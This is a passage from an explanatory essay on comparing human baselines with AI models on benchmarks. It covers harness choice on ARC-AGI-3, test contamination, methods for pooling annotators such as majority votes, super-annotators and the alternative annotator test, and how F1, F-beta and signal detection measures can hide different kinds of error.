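More information isn't always an advantage. People could open the Reddit thread around a comment, and so could some of the models, but this access didn't help GPT-5. On comments that could only be understood from the thread, it did better in a version of the test that never mentioned the thread. When it could open the thread, it did so for 106 comments, only 28 of which needed it. It was right 84% of the time when it looked and 94% of the time when it didn't, though the comments it looked up may have been harder.

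People and models can end up doing different tasks even when they get identical instructions. Hartmann's guidelines said that "everyone" and "no one" were plural. Models tended to follow this rule, but many people seem to have applied the guidelines' general rule that statements about all members of a category are generic. If Hartmann had accepted "generic" on the three affected comments, the average for the 20 people who passed a quality screen would have risen from 78.5% to 79.7%.

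*HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 673 multiple-choice questions about how fictional characters would respond to a situation, given memories from their lives. Four psychology students answered 150 of the questions. For each question, they saw the same 30 memories as the models did, and the same four options in the same order. The students averaged 80.8%, while the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 64.0% on the same questions.

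A separate test shows how much it mattered to give the students and the model the same information. When Peng and colleagues also gave the model a written profile of each character's personality, its score on the full benchmark rose from 64.9% to 77.7%. If the model had received the profile and the students had not, the students' lead would have looked like roughly 3 points instead of 17.

Some differences remained, and most of them favoured the students. They saw several example questions first, had no time limit and could go back to change their answers. They could also use one question to help answer another, because the 150 questions covered at most 64 situations and the wrong options in each question are the right answers for other characters in the same situation. A student who had matched a blunt reply to one character could rule it out for another, whereas the model saw each question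 separately. On the other hand, the students didn't have to read all 30 memories. Nobody has measured how much of the 17-point lead comes from these differences. Peng and colleagues could partly find out by asking new students only one question about each situation.

Sometimes people and models do the same task, but the figures come from different samples. In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) had people and a model match phrases in car adverts to features in the manufacturer's catalogue, such as heated seats. They tested whether the model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. Kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.682 between the model and people and 0.641 between pairs of people. But the first figure came from 1,301 records and the second from only the 108 that two people had both labelled.

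The mix of easy and hard records could produce a difference like this. The model chose exactly the same features as people on 74% to 82% of records where people had chosen one feature or none, but on only 14% to 34% of records where they had chosen more. Records with one feature or none made up 78% of the 1,301, and exact agreement was 67.2% overall. If they had made up only half, overall agreement would have been about 55%, close to the 52.5% agreement between pairs of people.

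Ventirozos and colleagues sensibly claim only that the model is as reliable as one more human annotator, not that it is better. They could probably say more, because the model later labelled all 5,440 records from the project. Calculating both kinds of agreement on the 108 shared records would remove the difference in samples, though the result would still be imprecise with so few records.

### Identical treatment or the best preparation

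Preparing people and models differently can reverse the result of a comparison. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over nested grammar, as in "The dogs that the girl the boys know feeds are barking", where "feeds" has to agree with "girl" and "are" with "dogs". Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people handled such sentences better than language models. In 2023, Lampinen noticed that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no introduction to the task. Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, and the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

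Lampinen trained the people and gave the models a substitute meant to serve the same purpose. This raises the question of whether equal conditions should mean treating people and models identically or preparing each as well as possible.

The main argument for identical treatment is that if people and models get the same instructions, tools and examples, these can't be the reason one side did better. It also stops a developer from adjusting the setup until its model wins. But the same treatment can be harder on one side. In one set of letter puzzles, researchers shuffled the alphabet and asked for the next item in a pattern. Models did much worse than with the normal alphabet, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the puzzles required counting positions in the new alphabet. People could do this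 by looking back at it, while the models of 2024 counted unreliably unless they could run code. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that researchers should match the demands a test makes on each side.

The best argument for thorough preparation is that it makes the comparison resemble the choice employers face. A law firm would compare a trained reviewer using familiar software with a model that a competent engineer had set up. Declerck and colleagues ask researchers to train and motivate people well because developers put so much effort into improving their systems. But preparation has no natural stopping point. A developer can spend months setting up its model, while the people in a baseline study often get an hour to prepare.

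Researchers can also mix the two standards by excusing people's mistakes as slips while treating models' mistakes as evidence that they lack an ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this habit using the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation", which means judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. A human baseline should include people's slips, because it measures what people actually do.

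The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning in unfamiliar game-like environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that controls its tools and what it remembers. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. An adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test.

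Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted harness. It scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Readers would view the model very differently depending on which score they saw.

OpenAI had argued for the adapted approach before either model came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

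People remember why they made their last move, so a model without that memory has a handicap that they don't. In this respect, the adapted harness is closer to the human conditions. But ARC Prize didn't adapt the test for its human participants, about 500 members of the public who played around nine games in 90 minutes without a scratch pad. The widely reported result that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels also comes from the adapted harness. People might have needed fewer actions too if they'd had a scratch pad.

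The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Excluding those who got stuck probably makes the baseline harder for the model to beat.

In a third setup, GPT-6 Astra could also run code, and it wrote programs to solve particular games, including one for finding routes through a maze. ARC Prize treats this result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no such help. It now publishes labeled standard and adapted scores side by side. Other benchmarks should do the same and, ideally, also test people with and without extra help.

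### Test items in the training data

A model may have an advantage over people because its training data can include the test, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where many benchmarks are available along with their answers. A person might have seen a few of the same questions, but is unlikely to remember hundreds of answers.

A fairly small leak can change who wins. If a share L of the test items has leaked, then:

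model's score = L × (score on leaked items) + (1 − L) × (score on new items)

Suppose 20% of the items have leaked into the model's training data, and the model gets all of those right and 70% of the rest. It will score 76%, which beats a human baseline of 74%. On items that neither the model nor the people had seen, the model would score 4 points lower than the people.

The effect can be very large. Declerck and colleagues cite a 2021 study that tested BART, an early language model, on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions it had to answer from memory. Some of the test questions and answers also appeared in the benchmark's training set. BART's accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% on questions where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training. Current models store far more facts, so their accuracy wouldn't fall this far, but their training data also includes much more of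 the web.

The most serious leaks include the answers. The Reddit comments in the pronoun study were public, so a model may have read them in training, but Hartmann's labels for them were not yet public. Hartmann has since published the labels so that others can check the work, which means a model trained from now on could learn them.

Human scores can help detect a leak. Suppose researchers write new questions in the same style as the old ones. People score 74% on the old set and 73% on the new one, while the model drops from 76% to 70%. The human scores suggest that the new questions are only slightly harder, so about 5 points of the model's old score may come from leaked answers. This check works less well if the new questions cover recent events, because people may have heard about them and the model's training data can't include them.

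Keeping the items secret is the most direct protection. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, says that the organisers report top scores only on task sets they keep wholly or partly private. But secrecy makes a human baseline harder to collect, because every participant could reveal the items. Two people took the private tasks of the first ARC-AGI test, the same ones the models were given, and scored 97% and 98%. Two people are too few to show how much human scores vary.

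*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that companies that use benchmark scores to show they comply with regulations should have to disclose whether anyone has tested the benchmark for contamination. They could do this without publishing the items. If a company also reports a human baseline, it should disclose whether the participants had web access, because a person with a search engine can look up a leaked answer too.

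## Turning several annotators into one human score

When several people answer the same items, researchers have to combine their answers into one score, and the method they choose can change that score by 20 points. Suppose five annotators each label 100 documents as relevant or not. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, four common methods would give these scores:

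| Method | How it works | Score | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annotator | Score each person against the answer key and take the mean | 80.0% | A typical person working alone |
| Majority vote | Score the answer that most of them gave | 94.2% | Five people who all label every document |
| Best annotator | Report the highest individual score | About 85% | The most skilled or luckiest of the five |
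| One against the rest | Score one person against the majority vote of the other four, with ties broken at random | 73.8% | A person compared with colleagues, when there is no separate key |

A model that is right 85% of the time would beat the average annotator by 5 points and lose to the majority vote by 9. For the last method, researchers have to score the model against the same four people's vote. Its score would drop to 77.7%, because that vote is wrong on about 10% of documents. The model would then lead the person, who scores 73.8%, by about 4 points. Comparing the person's 73.8% with the model's original 85% would make that lead look like 11 points.

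The average suits an employer who has one person read each document, while the majority vote suits one who pays five people to read it. The best annotator's score can be inflated by luck, as it is in this example, where all five people are equally good and the extra 5 points are due to chance. As with screening, researchers should pick the best person using different items from the ones they score.

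Some benchmarks mix these methods. Declerck and colleagues found that most SuperGLUE tasks use a majority vote for the human score. The human score of 80% on WiC, the word-sense task, is instead an average of four people's scores on small sets. They labelled mostly different items, so a majority vote wasn't possible. SuperGLUE's overall human score therefore combines group performance on some tasks with individual performance on WiC. People already beat the models on WiC, and a majority vote would probably have increased their lead.

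### What a majority vote adds

A vote of five is right when at least three of the five are right. If each person is right 80% of the time, independently, the probability is:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 94.2%

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five people are right. The majority vote is more accurate than a single person because when one person makes a mistake, the others usually outvote them.

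If all five people make the same mistakes, the majority vote also scores 80%. Most real groups fall somewhere between identical and independent mistakes. Suppose 10% of the documents fool everyone, and each person independently gets 88.9% of the rest right. Each person still scores 80% overall, but the vote scores 89.0%, and adding more annotators could not raise it above 90%.

Majority voting removes careless errors but reinforces common misunderstandings, so it can lower accuracy. On yes-or-no items that only 40% of people get right, a majority vote of five people is right 32% of the time.

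Voting also gives the human side several attempts at each item, so a fair comparison might take a vote over several of the model's answers too. Models seem to gain less from voting, probably because they tend to repeat their mistakes. In *AltRA-Test*, a vote over answers to three different prompts passed the test for replacing a human annotator in 41.3% of model-dataset pairs, compared with 37.3% for the best single prompt.

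### The missing reference answer in SQuAD

Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated SQuAD's original human score by comparing one person's answer to each question with the other people's answers. On a question with three answers, the person therefore had two references to match, while a model had three.

Suppose a good answer has a 60% chance of matching any one reference, independently of the others. The chance of matching at least one is 1 − 0.4², or 84%, with two references and 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, with three. A model scored against three references would therefore appear 9.6 points better than an equally good person scored against two.

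An extra reference answer helps most when a question has several acceptable answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most mismatches between people's answers came from including or leaving out inessential words. On the development set, people scored an F1 of 95.4% when the answer was a person's name but only 82.4% when it was a verb phrase, which can start and end in more places.

This handicap may explain much of the models' lead on SQuAD 1.1. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives the human scores as 82.3% for exact match and 91.2% for F1. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, models passed that F1 score in September 2018. Declerck and colleagues put the best systems 8.3 points ahead on exact match, at about 90.6%. If matches with each reference were independent, a person who scored 82.3% against two references would score 92.6% against three, above the best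 system. The actual gain from a third reference must be smaller, because an answer that misses one reference is more likely to miss the others.

Measuring human performance differently can change the score considerably. *NewsQA* (2016) reports a human F1 of 80.7% on SQuAD, whereas SQuAD's creators had measured 90.5% with another method. The best published model at the time scored 77.8%, about 3 points below the first figure and 13 below the second.

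*QuAC* (2018), a benchmark of questions asked in conversation, uses a simple fix. If a question has n reference answers, QuAC scores the model against every possible set of n − 1 of them and averages the results. In the example above, the model would be scored against two references at a time and get 84%, the same as the person. *MeeQA* (2023), which covers questions about meeting transcripts, uses the same fix and describes SQuAD's human and model results as not comparable.

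*FQuAD* (2020), a French version of SQuAD, instead scores each of the three human answers against the other two and averages the results. This removes the luck of choosing one answer, but each answer still has only two references to match.

Scoring people and models against the same number of references makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't make either score accurate. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) found that F1 scores for models' answers are lower than human judges' ratings, and that the gap shrinks as references are added. Dropping a reference therefore makes both people and models look worse than they are.

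### Natural Questions and the super-annotator

*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest evidence of how pooling affects precision and recall. Its questions are real Google searches. An annotator sees a question and a Wikipedia page, and selects a "long answer", usually a paragraph, that contains everything needed to answer the question. The annotator then selects a short answer within it, such as a name, if there is one. If the page doesn't answer the question, the annotator marks it as having no answer. Annotators found a long answer for 49% of questions.

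Four of the paper's authors, who had written the guidelines, checked 139 of the long answers. They judged 59% to be correct, 31% correct but debatable and 10% wrong. A debatable answer would satisfy one reasonable person but leave another with doubts, so an annotator could justifiably select it or leave the question blank.

To study this variation, Kwiatkowski and colleagues collected 25 annotations for each of 302 questions. People often disagreed without anyone being wrong. For a question about where blood goes after leaving the heart's right ventricle, the 25 annotators gave 11 different correct short answers. Fourteen chose all or part of "to the lungs", six chose something more precise, and five thought no short answer was adequate.

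The scoring rule for the benchmark uses five annotations per question:

- If at least two of the five annotators found an answer, the system must give an answer that matches at least one of theirs.
- If fewer than two found an answer, the system must say that there is none.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues then split the 25 annotations into five that served as the answer key and 20 that they combined into a "super-annotator". The super-annotator's answer was the most popular one among the 20 people, or no answer if fewer than 8 of them found one. They scored a single annotator against the same kind of key.

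| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, single annotator | 80.4% | 67.6% | 73.4% |
| Long answers, super-annotator | 90.0% | 84.6% | 87.2% |
| Short answers, single annotator | 63.4% | 52.6% | 57.5% |
| Short answers, super-annotator | 79.1% | 72.6% | 75.7% |

Pooling mainly reduced omissions. For every 100 questions with a long answer in the key, a single annotator gives about 68 correct answers and 16 incorrect ones. The super-annotator gives about 85 correct and 9 incorrect, which is 17 more correct answers and 7 fewer incorrect ones. Because the single annotator gives only 16 incorrect answers, at most half of the 32 misses can be wrong paragraphs, and the rest must be blanks.

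The low threshold helps explain this. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of finding an answer. A single annotator misses it 40% of the time, but a group of 20 misses it only about 2% of the time if 8 votes are enough. If the rule required a strict majority of at least 11, the group would miss it 24% of the time. Researchers who pool annotators are therefore also choosing a balance between precision and recall, even if they consider the vote neutral.

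Kwiatkowski and colleagues treat the super-annotator's scores as an effective upper limit for models. The best system in the paper had 52.7% precision and 57.0% recall on long answers, well below even the single annotator. But a later model with an F1 of 80% would be 7 points above the single annotator and 7 points below the 20-person super-annotator, so whether it beat the human baseline would depend on which score was used.

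### How a model can beat every annotator by predicting the consensus

Kwiatkowski and colleagues argue that a model trained on individual people's answers can outscore any one of those people. The argument has five steps:

1. Each training label comes from one annotator chosen at random, so it is one draw from the range of answers that the whole pool would give.
2. The five annotations in the answer key are further draws from the same range.
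3. An annotator who takes the test also provides just one draw, which will sometimes be an unusual answer or an unnecessary blank.
4. A model that sees many labelled questions can learn how likely annotators are to give each answer, even though each training question has only one label.
5. The model can then always choose the answer most likely to be marked correct, so it will usually outscore a single draw.

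For example, suppose 60% of annotators would select a certain paragraph and the rest would leave the question blank. The chance that at least two of the five people behind the key select it is 91.3%. A model that estimates this rate accurately will always select the paragraph and be marked correct 91.3% of the time. A single annotator selects it only 60% of the time and is marked correct 58.3% of the time. Under this scoring rule, a model should answer whenever more than about 31% of annotators would, even if most would leave the question blank.

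The argument depends most on the fourth step. A model has to learn the pool's habits well enough to predict them on new questions, and nothing guarantees that it will. Kwiatkowski and colleagues support the argument with the super-annotator, which beats a single person by predicting the consensus. But the super-annotator had 20 people's answers to the question being scored, which a model doesn't have.

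A model could win this way while understanding each page no better than a typical annotator, only by avoiding unusual answers. The win also wouldn't show that the model is better than a group of people, since a group can find the consensus by voting. If most annotators misread a question, the model would get credit for predicting their mistake. To find out whether the model understands more, researchers could ask experts to judge the questions on which it and the pooled annotators disagree, without telling them which answer is whose.

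### The alternative annotator test

Predicting the consensus is also the best strategy in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, a procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators when no answer key exists. It requires at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. For each person in turn, researchers:

1. Set that person's labels aside.
2. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining people agree with the model, and what share agree with the person left out.
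3. Count how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the person's figure minus a margin, ε.

The model passes if it beats at least half of the people in this way, after a correction for running several tests. Suppose Ana, Ben and the model label a document relevant, and Cara labels it irrelevant. When Cara is left out, the model agrees with both Ana and Ben while Cara agrees with neither, so the model wins. When Ana is left out, she and the model both agree with Ben and disagree with Cara, so they tie.

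The margin accounts for models being cheaper than people. The paper recommends 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. With a margin of 0.2, a model could pass by doing at least as well as an expert on 75% of items, even if the expert did at least as well as the model on 85%. Passing therefore doesn't mean that the model is as good as the people. The result can also depend heavily on the margin. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with margins above 0.3, and nearly all failed with margins below 0.05. To test whether a model is better than people, researchers should set the margin to zero and, as the paper advises, use an independent answer key.

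On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, passed with some form of prompting. The results varied within datasets too. On images of skin lesions, every model passed on questions about colour, but they struggled with questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical.

The paper proves that a model that always gives the majority answer can never lose to a human annotator in step 3. If the annotator left out gave the majority answer, the two tie. Otherwise, at least as many annotators chose the majority answer as chose the left-out annotator's answer, and leaving that annotator out removes one vote for their answer, so the model wins. An expert who correctly disagrees with everyone else will therefore always lose to a model that repeats the common mistake.

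A model can also do well because the labels are lopsided. On one task, rating whether summaries were consistent with their source articles, the majority of annotators gave 89% of summaries the top score of 5. Mistral-v3, a small model, passed because it also gave mostly 5s, while stronger models that used the whole scale failed. The paper suggests giving more weight to items with rare labels.

Counting how many people the model beats is useful when a few annotators are very weak. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people. This method requires each person to rate enough items to be compared with the model individually. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 annotators rate 10 pairs of texts each, which was too few to test the model against any one of them. It instead left out each annotator in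 turn and reported how often the model did at least as well as that person, averaged over all annotators.

### Replacing one person in the group

Another approach is to replace a person with the model and see whether the group's agreement changes. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. It calculates alpha for a group of people, then recalculates it with the model in place of each person in turn, and repeats this on many random samples of the items. The model passes if the average change is reliably smaller than a margin based on how much alpha differs between two separate groups of people.

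He and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on film ratings and on judgments of whether politicians' statements were true.

| | People only | With the model | With random labels | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film ratings, 19 people | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 | Passed |
| Truth of statements, 43 people | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 | Failed |

The model failed the test on the statements even though alpha barely changed, because the margin was small and uncertain and the test couldn't rule out a meaningful difference. Replacing one person with random labels changed alpha by only 0.008, since one person has little influence in a group of 43. The test isn't very informative about a model if it can hardly distinguish random labels from human ones.

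The film result is also less impressive than it looks. People agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, so the model had little agreement to disrupt. He et al. asked the model, which had not watched the films, to rate them as "an average movie watcher", and it presumably relied on what it had learned about the films' reputations.

This test requires agreement to stay about the same, so it can also fail a model that is more careful than the person it replaces, since agreement should then rise. *AltRA-Test* avoids this by only checking whether agreement falls too far. By default, it allows disagreement to grow by at most 10%. *AltRA-Test* recommends using its test only when people's alpha is at least 0.2, because in simulations a model that answered at random could pass when alpha was below 0.1.

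*AltRA-Test* also includes a rare check against known answers, using a set of small photographs on which the average person was 94% accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works where people are usually right.

### Estimating a group's opinion

On some tasks, the consensus is what researchers want to know. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people and models could estimate the share of women, men or non-binary people who would find an online comment toxic. At least 50 members of each group had judged each of 120 comments for themselves, and the share of each group who called a comment toxic served as the correct answer. Separate human annotators and several models then estimated that share without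 seeing the judgments.

For all three groups, a single estimate from one of the GPT models tested was closer to the truth than a single person's estimate. Models could be more accurate than even annotators from the group in question. For women's opinion, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average judgment of three to five women.

The comparison with women's own judgments is easy to beat, because one yes-or-no answer is a poor estimate of a divided group's opinion. If 70% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's answer counts as either 0% or 100%, for an average squared error of 0.21. Someone who guessed 50% without reading the comment would have a squared error of 0.04, about the same as the average of five women's answers. Guessing 50% would do badly on comments that nearly everyone judges the same way, so the models must have done more than that. The comparison with people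 who also estimated percentages is more convincing.

Amin and colleagues explain the results with a formula for the expected squared error of an average of k estimates:

error = bias² + rV + (1 − r)V / k

Bias is how far the estimates are off on average, V is how much individual estimates vary around that average, and r is the correlation between different people's errors. Adding people shrinks only the last term. If r is 0.25, averaging five people's estimates removes 60% of the variation, and adding more people can never remove more than 75%. Shared mistakes limit a majority vote in the same way.

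People's estimates varied a lot and tended to be too low. The models' estimates were less biased and varied much less, so their advantage was greatest when the human score averaged only a few annotators. Averaging repeated answers from one model helped little because the answers were already similar. Combining models from different families helped slightly, but the combinations were often still worse than the best single model.

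Giving a model more time to reason sometimes made its estimates worse. The models' written reasoning suggests that they began applying their own definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people would react. Only one model was tested on a second dataset, which covered the safety of chatbot conversations. Its error rose as the target group became more specific and was generally higher for smaller racial groups.

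People did better at predicting differences between groups. Amin and colleagues found that people significantly outperformed most models at identifying comments that men and non-binary people would judge differently. A model can predict average opinion well by learning what most people find offensive, but this doesn't help it identify the comments that a small group would judge differently.

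## How two equal F1 scores can hide different errors

A person and a model can have the same F1 and make very different mistakes. In the earlier example, a person read 1,000 documents, 120 of them relevant, and found 72 of the relevant ones, missed 48 and raised 8 false alarms. Suppose a model labels the same documents and finds 108 of the relevant ones, misses 12 and raises 72 false alarms.

| | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
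|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 72 | 48 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Model | 108 | 12 | 72 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The scores tie because F1 treats misses and false alarms as the same kind of error. In terms of counts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The person makes 56 errors while finding 72 relevant documents, and the model makes 84 while finding 108. Both make about 0.78 errors per relevant document found, so both have an F1 score of 0.72. Anyone using the results would still notice a difference. The person returns 80 documents, of which 8 are irrelevant, and misses 48 relevant ones. The model returns 180, of which 72 are irrelevant, and misses 12.

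Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, give a similar example of two classifiers that each have an F1 of 0.769. One has a precision of 0.942 and a recall of 0.650, while the other has a precision of 0.654 and a recall of 0.933. They conclude that nobody should report F1 without also reporting precision and recall.

### The curve of equal F1

Many other combinations of precision (P) and recall (R) give an F1 of 0.72. To find them, start from F1 = 2PR / (P + R) and multiply both sides by P + R:

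F1 × P + F1 × R = 2PR

Collecting the terms that contain R gives R × (2P − F1) = F1 × P, so:

R = F1 × P / (2P − F1)

For the person, this is 0.72 × 0.90 / (1.80 − 0.72) = 0.60. For the model, it is 0.72 × 0.60 / (1.20 − 0.72) = 0.90.

| Precision | Recall | Errors in 1,000 documents | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.56 | 53 | No false alarms |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 56 | The person |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 67 | As many misses as false alarms |
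| 0.60 | 0.90 | 84 | The model |
| 0.56 | 1.00 | 93 | No misses |

On a graph of recall against precision, the points with equal F1 form a curve that bends towards the corner where both are zero. The person and the model are near opposite ends of it. F1 derives from a measure in Van Rijsbergen's *Information Retrieval* (1979). The book justifies the bend by assuming diminishing returns, meaning that someone who gives up a point of precision to gain a point of recall may refuse the same trade again. Christen and colleagues object that the choice of the harmonic mean is arbitrary, because other averages, such as the geometric mean, also produce curves of this shape.

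They also point out that F1 equals an ordinary weighted average of precision (P) and recall (R) in which the weight on recall is P / (P + R). F1 therefore gives recall a weight of 60% for the person but 40% for the model.

### What the errors cost

If all errors count equally, the person does better, with 56 errors against the model's 84. But misses and false alarms are rarely equally serious. If a miss counts k times as much as a false alarm, the person's weighted error total is 8 + 48k and the model's is 72 + 12k. The totals are equal at k ≈ 1.8, and the model does better when k is larger. If a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, for example, the totals are 488 for the person and 192 for the model.

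For two annotators who label the same documents and tie on F1, this break-even point is always 2/F1 − 1, because each extra document found must come with that many extra false alarms to leave F1 unchanged. It is 3 when F1 is 0.5, about 1.8 when F1 is 0.72 and 1.2 when F1 is 0.9. Researchers who rank annotators by F1 are therefore treating one missed document as equal to a number of false alarms that depends on how high the scores are, and probably few of them know what that number is.

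The relative harm of misses and false alarms depends on what happens after the flagging. In the task studied in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2024), misses are more damaging because a study that screeners wrongly exclude never reaches the medical review, while a false alarm only takes someone's time to read the full text.

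*Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) describes the reverse case, in software that detects internal ocean waves in satellite images. An expert has to check each false alarm, but the system usually catches a missed wave when it processes the data again. The developers therefore maximise precision while keeping recall at 0.80 or above. They need this minimum because reprocessing recovers only random misses, not types of wave that the system can't recognise. The person in the document example would fall below the same minimum despite having much higher precision.

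### Weighting recall or precision with F-beta

F-beta is a version of F1 that can favour one kind of error over the other:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

When β is 1, this is F1. Values above 1 put more weight on recall, and values below 1 put more on precision. The usual alternatives are F2 and F0.5:

| | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Model | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

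Van Rijsbergen describes β as how many times as much importance a user attaches to recall as to precision. More exactly, a user with a β of 2 gains equally from a small rise in either one when recall is twice precision, as with 0.8 and 0.4. (The book prints this ratio upside down, but the formula implies recall divided by precision.)

Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, derive the β at which two sets of results tie. In terms of the person's counts (1) and the model's (2), it is:

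β² = (TP₁ × FP₂ − TP₂ × FP₁) / (TP₂ × FN₁ − TP₁ × FN₂)

Here the numerator and denominator are both 4,320, so β is exactly 1. Any higher value favours the model and any lower value favours the person, so a researcher who chooses β after seeing the results can decide which of them gets the higher score.

Piérard and colleagues also propose ranking systems with the β whose ranking is equally far from the rankings by precision and by recall. They measure the distance between two rankings by how many swaps of neighbouring systems it takes to turn one into the other. In a medical-imaging contest with 16 entries, this β was about 0.43, and any β above about 1.5 gave the same ranking as recall alone. Their results are good evidence that F1 isn't a neutral compromise. But the "optimal" β depends on which systems entered the contest, not on how harmful each kind of error is. Someone who knows how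 harmful the errors are can add up the harm directly instead of using F-beta.

### When relevant documents are rare

Suppose the same person and model search another 1,000 documents, of which only 10 are relevant. If each finds the same share of the relevant documents as before and wrongly flags the same share of the irrelevant ones, their F1 scores will no longer be equal.

Let g be the prevalence, R the recall and f the false-alarm rate, which is the share of irrelevant documents that the annotator flags. In N documents, the annotator makes N × g × R correct flags and N × (1 − g) × f false ones, so:

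precision = gR / (gR + (1 − g)f)

In the original set, the person's false-alarm rate was 8/880, or 0.9%, and the model's was 72/880, or 8.2%. If recall and false-alarm rates stay the same in a set of 1,000 documents with 10 relevant ones, the person finds 6 and raises 9 false alarms, for a precision of 0.40. The model finds 9 and raises 81 false alarms, for a precision of 0.10.

| Relevant documents | Person's precision | Model's precision | Person's F1 | Model's F1 |
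|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 in 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 120 in 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 10 in 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

The model's F1 is much higher than the human's when half the documents are relevant and much lower when one in a hundred is, though neither annotator has changed. A team that tests on a balanced sample to save on labelling could report a large lead for a model that will have a lower F1 than people in actual use.

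Switching to F2 doesn't solve this. With 10 relevant documents, F2 is 0.55 for the person and 0.35 for the model, so the person ranks higher despite having lower recall, even though F2 gives recall more weight than precision. The model would score higher only with a β above about 3.7. Piérard and colleagues show that as the positive class becomes rarer, the ranking by F-beta approaches the ranking by precision, whatever the value of β. The model's errors now do less total harm than the person's only if one miss is worse than 24 false alarms.

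Researchers can measure recall and the false-alarm rate on a convenient sample and then calculate precision at the prevalence expected in practice. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives a formula for F-beta that skips the step of calculating precision. For F1, it is:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + f × (1 − g)/g)

This calculation assumes that the two rates stay the same when prevalence changes, but they may not. Most of the extra irrelevant documents in a real collection might be obviously off-topic, which would lower the false-alarm rate. People who rarely see a relevant document might also lose concentration and miss more of them. A low false-alarm rate is also hard to measure. The person's rate is based on 8 false alarms, and with 12, the predicted precision at 1% prevalence would be 0.31 instead of 0.40.

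### Separating skill from willingness to flag

Signal detection theory separates an annotator's willingness to flag documents from the ability to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones. It assumes that each document gives the annotator some evidence of its relevance, and that the annotator flags every document whose evidence exceeds a fixed threshold. In the simplest version, the amounts of evidence for relevant and irrelevant documents follow separate bell curves with the same spread, and the curve for relevant documents has a higher mean.

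The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d-prime and measures skill. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point halfway between the peaks. A positive c means that the annotator is cautious about flagging. The formulas are:

d-prime = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28.

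| | z(recall) | z(false-alarm rate) | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.25 | −2.36 | 2.6 | 1.05 |
| Model | 1.28 | −1.39 | 2.7 | 0.06 |

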